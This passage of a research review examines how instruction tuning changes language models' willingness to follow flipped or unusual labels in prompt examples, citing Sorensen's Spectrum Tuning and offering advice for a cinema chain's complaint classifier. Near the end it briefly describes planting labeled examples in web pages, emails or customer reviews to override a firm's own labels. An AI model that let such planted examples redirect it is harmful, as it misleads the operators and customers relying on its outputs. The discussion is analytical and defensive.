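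That is less than half the gain that Flan-PaLM-8B showed. Two differences in the design might explain why. Phang started from a base model, which had no effects of instruction tuning to undo, and he compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so better answer formatting couldn't raise the score. He also found that performance could drop considerably when the test labels came from a different distribution of random strings than the training labels, and he adjusted the test labels to reduce the mismatch. This casts some doubt on whether symbol tuning teaches a model to accept any label at all. Phang didn't test flipped labels, so the most striking result of the original paper still lacks a replication. (Spectrum Tuning, from Sorensen and colleagues, is a later and different attempt to restore steerability by fine-tuning.)

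### Fine-tuning on the flipped task itself

A user with one unusual labeling scheme could train a model on that scheme directly instead of restoring its general use of examples. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tried this with Gemma-2 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The task was to read a list of movements and say whether they lead back to the starting point. The flipped version swapped the answers, so "No" was correct when they did.

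The researchers compared three methods, using 3 to 150 labeled examples. The first put examples in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. The second fine-tuned the model on individual examples and gave it none at test time. The third fine-tuned it on prompts that contained other examples, and supplied examples again at test time. Prompting alone did very poorly with the flipped labels. Both kinds of fine-tuning did much better, and the third method did best.

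With fewer than ten examples, the model fine-tuned on individual examples scored higher only because it was close to guessing. The models with examples in their prompts scored below chance because they worked out the route correctly and then gave the unflipped answer. Both kinds of fine-tuning improved substantially when training and testing included a sentence stating that all the answers were flipped.

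This is good practical evidence that a small labeled dataset can overcome a strong prior. It is much weaker evidence about in-context learning, because the mapping never changed and the model could have stored the flip in its weights. Symbol tuning prevents this by changing the labels from prompt to prompt. Given a prompt with ordinary labels, the fine-tuned model should return to the ordinary answers if it reads its examples, and keep reversing them if it has memorized the flip. The paper reports no such test, and it covers flipped labels for only one model and one task.

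## Steering deployed assistants with examples

People who build on a commercial assistant use examples to convey a house style, one customer's tastes or a private meaning for a common word. They rarely want flipped labels, but these uses also require the model to depart from what it would otherwise predict, so post-training could make them harder too. Sorensen and colleagues tested this on a far wider range of tasks than the flipped-label studies did.

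### Spectrum Suite

Spectrum Suite is a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many ask the model to predict one person's opinions or preferences. Others use random draws from a distribution, or sets of interchangeable texts such as poems in a particular form. A typical prompt describes the task and then lists examples, such as a person's answers to earlier survey questions, and the model has to predict the next answer. General knowledge is of limited help, because the model has to work out what this person is like.

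The team compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of up to 1,024 tokens. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 comparisons, raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33. (The paper gives the total as 76, but these figures add up to 75, which matches 25 tasks across three model families.) At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results in each direction. Two of the seven improvements were on predicting a person's chatbot preferences, which is close to what chat training optimizes.

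The researchers ran the same test on eight datasets that measure general capabilities. Tuning raised accuracy in 8 of the 24 comparisons and lowered it in only 2. Tuned models could therefore still use examples to bring out a skill they already had, but they had more trouble when the examples had to change their default predictions.

The benign-prompt explanation doesn't fit these results well. A list of someone's survey answers doesn't look like a set of labeling mistakes, so a tendency to treat prompts as well-meant and correct shouldn't make a model discount the answers. Tuning could instead have strengthened the model's prior about how people in general would answer, which fits better. A partial loss of learning ability would fit too.

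Significant drops were common across the whole suite, but on the five multiple-choice tasks that the researchers set aside for testing their own method, the drops were small enough for a few gains to cancel them. On those tasks, the base models averaged 42.6% accuracy over the three families and the tuned models 42.7%. The tuned models were worse at predicting survey answers in every family, but gains on the other tasks made up for it.

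### Higher loss at the same accuracy

Sorensen and colleagues also measured the loss on each answer:

$$-\log p(y_k \mid z, y_0, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

Here $z$ is the task description and $y_0, \dots, y_{k-1}$ are the earlier answers. If a task has inputs, such as survey questions, the model also receives those. By this measure, tuning looks much more harmful. The tuned Gemma and Qwen models did worse than their base models in all 50 comparisons. Tuned Llama did worse in 11 of 25 comparisons and better in 3.

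Loss goes up when a model learns little from the examples, but also when it assigns too much probability to its answers. Suppose two models each pick the right answer to a four-option question 40% of the time. The first gives its pick a probability of 40% and each of the others 20%, for an average loss of 1.33 nats. The second gives its pick 97% and each of the others 1%, so its average loss is 2.78 nats, even though it is right just as often.

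Much of the increase in Spectrum Suite seems to be of this second kind. For example, in the survey task, the model predicts a person's answers from up to 20 earlier ones. In the number game, it predicts whether a person will judge that a number belongs to a hidden set.

| Task and family | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Accuracy, Spectrum | Loss, base | Loss, tuned | Loss, Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
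| Survey, Gemma | 42.1 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
| Survey, Qwen | 41.1 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.48 |
| Survey, Llama | 41.6 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| Number game, Gemma | 64.3 | 65.6 | 70.2 | 0.71 | 1.80 | 0.64 |
| Number game, Qwen | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 0.70 | 1.28 | 0.62 |
| Number game, Llama | 62.5 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

*Accuracy in percent and loss in nats. "Spectrum" is the base model after Spectrum Tuning, described below.*

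All three tuned models were more accurate than their base models on the number game, but the tuned Gemma and Qwen models had far higher loss than the 0.69 a model would get by giving each answer to a yes-or-no question a 50% probability. A model that is right two-thirds of the time can have a loss that high only if it is very confident when it is wrong.

The paper's calibration figures, which compare a model's average confidence with how often it is right, support the same conclusion. On the survey task, the two differed by 1.5 percentage points for base Gemma and by 22.3 for tuned Gemma. Calibration was worse after tuning in all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. However, tuned Llama was better calibrated than its base model on four of the five tasks, so post-training doesn't have to cause overconfidence.

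Sorensen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning contributes, because it rewards the single best output. Suppose 60% of people would choose answer A and 40% answer B, and a model scores one point each time it matches a randomly chosen person's answer. It averages 0.60 points if it always says A, but $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ if it says A 60% of the time and B 40%. Next-token prediction instead gives the lowest loss to a model that assigns 60% probability to A and 40% to B.

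Anyone who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers a person should check would miss many of the wrong answers if the model is overconfident.

### Spectrum Tuning

The paper offers three hypotheses for why tuned models are harder to steer but tests none of them. The first is the stronger-prior explanation again: tuning may create priors so strong that examples can't override them. Tuning may also optimize too heavily for tasks with one right answer, which could produce overconfidence without changing the model's prior about a particular word. Finally, it may overfit models to particular benchmarks.

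The team's remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is a form of supervised training:

1. Take a task, write out its description, and add its examples in random order.
2. Leave out the description in one prompt out of five, so that the model has to infer the task.
3. Train the model to predict each example's output from everything before it, ignoring its predictions of the inputs.

For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers the description allows. For later outputs, it lowers its loss by using the examples to narrow that range. Ordinary instruction data usually has one answer per prompt, so it gives less practice at this. Like symbol tuning, the method rewards the use of examples, but its answers are real ones that vary between people or random draws.

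The researchers trained the models for one pass through about 38,800 sequences, then tested them on tasks from data sources not used in training. On multiple-choice tasks, loss was lower than the base model's in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy matched the base model's in 10 comparisons, was higher in 3 and was lower in 2. The worst result was for Llama on a task called "flight", where accuracy fell from 42.0% to 33.4%. On free-text tasks, the new models matched the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons and did better in 4.

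These models started as base models, which had had no chat training, so they never lost their steerability and it would be misleading to say they recovered it. A side experiment that started from the instruction-tuned models is a better test of recovery. In the table below, a loss of 1.00 equals that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models.

| | Multiple-choice loss | Free-text loss |
|---|---|---|
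| Base model | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 2.62 | 1.30 |
| Instruction-tuned model after Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 | 1.05 |

*Averages over the three families, relative to the standard Spectrum-tuned models.*

A fairly short round of training undid most of the increase in loss. This is evidence against permanent damage to learning ability, and it is consistent with how quickly symbol tuning affected Flan-PaLM. But accuracy rose by only about 4%, so the training probably corrected mainly overconfidence.

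Another side experiment is relevant to the second hypothesis. It compared base models trained on 3,900 sequences of capability data with base models trained on the same amount of Spectrum Suite data in the same format. Both had the same multiple-choice loss. Training on tasks with a right answer therefore doesn't make a model hard to steer when the amount of training is small and each sequence contains many examples. The hypothesis could still hold for commercial post-training, which is far heavier and often uses reinforcement learning.

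Spectrum-tuned models also give more varied answers. Given only descriptions of 22 open-ended tasks and asked for 100 answers to each, Spectrum-tuned Gemma produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers per task, compared with 6.2 for instruction-tuned Gemma. But Spectrum-tuned models are poor substitutes for an assistant because they generally do worse than instruction-tuned models on standard benchmarks, weren't trained on chat, and have no safeguards against harmful requests.

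### A word with a house meaning

A firm with a legitimate reason to reverse a label has to choose between several methods. For example, a cinema chain might want an assistant to check customer reviews for complaints and record the results in its database. The database uses labels in the same way as medical tests, so "positive" means that a review contains a complaint and "negative" means that it doesn't.

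The chain could add more demonstrations by pasting dozens of labeled reviews into the prompt. This can work even with a tuned model, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eventually adopted rotated labels in long prompts. But it may take many examples and, as Kossen and colleagues found, may leave the model less certain of its answers.

The choice of examples may matter as much as their number, because several rules could explain the same labels.

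| Review | Ordinary sentiment | Reversed sentiment | Complaint found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cast was superb." | positive | negative | negative |
| "I left after twenty minutes." | negative | positive | positive |
| "A wonderful film, but the heating was broken." | positive | negative | positive |

The first two reviews are evidence against ordinary sentiment, but adding more like them won't distinguish between the other two rules. That takes mixed reviews like the third. If one review in ten is mixed and the model has learned reversed sentiment, it will still be 90% accurate, but all its errors will be complaints that nobody answers. The chain should therefore include mixed reviews in its examples and score them separately when it tests the prompt.

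Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly criticizes OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. He writes that many of its new examples have answers that were never in doubt, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

A one-sentence written definition, such as "Answer 'positive' if the review contains a complaint", rules out both wrong readings at once. Large chat models mostly follow stated reversals, but small ones often don't. Adding a few examples can help, as it did for GPT-4 with swapped label names. A definition that gives the reason for the odd usage may also look less like a typo than a bare statement that the labels are reversed, though this is a guess.

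The chain could rename the labels "A" and "B" and have its software convert the answer before storing it. Models learn arbitrary labels like these faster than flipped ones but more slowly than ordinary ones. The best names are therefore probably "complaint" and "no complaint", because their usual meanings match the rule and the model has no prior to overcome. Renaming doesn't work if the assistant has to use "positive" in the chain's sense in its own prose, such as in a weekly summary for staff.

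Bornschein and colleagues' experiment with reversed answers favors fine-tuning over prompting alone, but it covers only one model and one task. Fine-tuning also takes more work than editing a prompt, and the chain would have to fine-tune again whenever it changed models.

These findings come from different models and tasks, so any ranking is partly a matter of judgment. Renaming the labels looks like the best first step, since it takes one line of code and avoids the conflict. If the labels can't be renamed, there is better evidence for using a definition with a few well-chosen examples than for using a long list of examples with no explanation. Fine-tuning makes sense if that fails, or if there are enough reviews to make a long prompt expensive.

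Whatever the chain chooses, it should repeat its tests whenever the model changes, because a prompt written for one model may not suit the next. One sign of this is that OpenAI's prompting advice differs by model. In July 2026, OpenAI added separate prompting guides for eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, to its developer documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026).

### Who benefits when a model resists

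Resistance to flipped labels helps when the flip is an accident, such as a swapped spreadsheet column. It also limits the damage from careless labeling, as the Falcon results showed.

Somebody with bad intentions might also plant labeled examples in the web pages, emails or customer reviews that an assistant reads. Spectrum-tuned models show the risk of having no resistance to such examples, since they try to follow the description and examples whatever the content. Sorensen and colleagues note that base models do too.

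People with unusual preferences lose the most when an assistant resists the examples in its prompt. Someone who wants emails in an odd personal style, or predictions about a person with atypical opinions, gets something closer to the average. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a base model, if available, may be preferable for matching a particular user. They also point out that an agent acting on someone's behalf needs to know what that person wants and recognize when it is unsure enough to ask.

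However, resistance protects a model's defaults and does little to protect a customization that goes against them. Suppose a customer ends a review with several examples that label complaints "negative". In a chain that uses the ordinary meanings, these examples agree with the existing labels and change nothing. In the chain with the reversed database, they contradict the firm's own examples, and both the usual meaning of "negative" and their position near the end of the prompt favor the customer's version.

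Kossen and colleagues, who found that later examples count for more, give a related warning about prompt-based alignment, which means shaping a model's behavior with text in its prompt instead of further training. They write that this text may not override what the model learned in pretraining, and that later user input could easily override the text.

The experiments support the second half only indirectly, because they used plain prompts in which every example had the same status, and none of the models had been through RLHF. A chat template marks the developer's text and the user's separately, and training may have taught the assistant to give the developer's more weight. How far this offsets the advantage of later text probably varies a great deal between models, given how widely they differed in Camassa and Shiller's tests of instructions against demonstrated patterns.

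### What OpenAI wants its models to infer

A fixed level of resistance to flipped labels can't suit both the accidental column swap and the reversed database, because the right response depends on who supplied the examples and why. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, now gives its models some direction on this. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions.

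Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the Spec that warns against two mistakes: following instructions only literally, and deciding privately what someone "really" wants. An assistant makes the first mistake if it copies an accidental column swap, and the second if it ignores the cinema chain's thirty consistent examples. OpenAI says the model should seek clarification where needed. The same approach applies to developers' instructions.

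Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, gives the example of an agent that normally pays invoices automatically but asks before paying when the bank details have changed. An assistant could ask a similar question when it sees reversed labels. That would work in a conversation, but not in a program that accepts only "positive" or "negative". A developer could allow a third answer, such as "check labels", during a trial run on the first few reviews.

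The Spec also has a new section on context, which covers earlier conversations, stored memories and files. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the section explains how models should use this evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. Cornelißen reports that preferences a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority. These levels come from OpenAI's chain of command. Under it, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model should obey the Spec and any relevant instructions that OpenAI, the developer or the user has given, including in cases where not everyone would agree with the outcome.

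Labeled examples fit awkwardly into this scheme because a developer chooses them deliberately and puts them where instructions go, but the model still has to infer the rule. If they count as evidence about preferences, a prompt that begins "Classify the sentiment of this review" and continues with flipped labels should get ordinary answers, because the explicit instruction takes precedence. Krishna Kumar's flipped prompts had this form, so on that reading, the resistance he measured in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is what OpenAI would want from its own models. The cinema chain should therefore make sure that no leftover instruction contradicts its examples.

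Some defaults may change only on explicit request. Newsroom America reports that users and developers can ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. Mowshowitz says that implicit signals can override weaker defaults. A few examples might therefore change the tone of an assistant's replies but not its habit of approaching contested questions objectively.

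The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that they do not yet fully behave that way. So a developer can't use the Spec to predict how a GPT model will respond to flipped labels.

### Why outsiders can't make the paired comparison

Anyone with access to a commercial assistant can measure how readily it follows ordinary, flipped and arbitrary labels by putting each kind in a prompt and scoring the answers. Measuring the effect of post-training also requires running the same prompts on the base model, which companies often withhold.

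An assistant's score alone is not enough to tell whether post-training made it more or less resistant to flipped labels. Suppose an assistant follows flipped labels on 70% of reviews. Post-training made it more resistant if its base model would have followed them on 95%, but less resistant if the base model would have followed them on only 50%. The LEAPS scores of commercial models have the same limitation.

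An older model from the same company is a poor substitute for the unavailable base model, as the mismatch between GPT-3 and InstructGPT showed. Outsiders can't remove the company's own training from a closed model, but they can add training to some closed models, as Dierking and colleagues did with GPT-4.1 mini, and measure how that changes the response to a prompt.

Outsiders can't get the most capable base models, partly for safety reasons. Base models are useful in these experiments because they follow any description and examples, but Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could be dangerous if it had advanced capabilities. They say this is one justification for keeping some base models from the public.

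Pairs of open-weight base and tuned models are the best available stand-in for deployed assistants, but they are much smaller. Sorensen and colleagues tested nothing above 14 billion parameters. They see no reason why their findings should not hold for larger models, but say this still needs testing. Size mattered in the older flipped-label studies, so tuning may affect large models differently from small ones.

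A company could settle the question for its own models without releasing their weights. It would need to test the base model and the finished assistant on all three kinds of label, using the same plain prompts, and publish the scores and the probabilities for each permitted answer.
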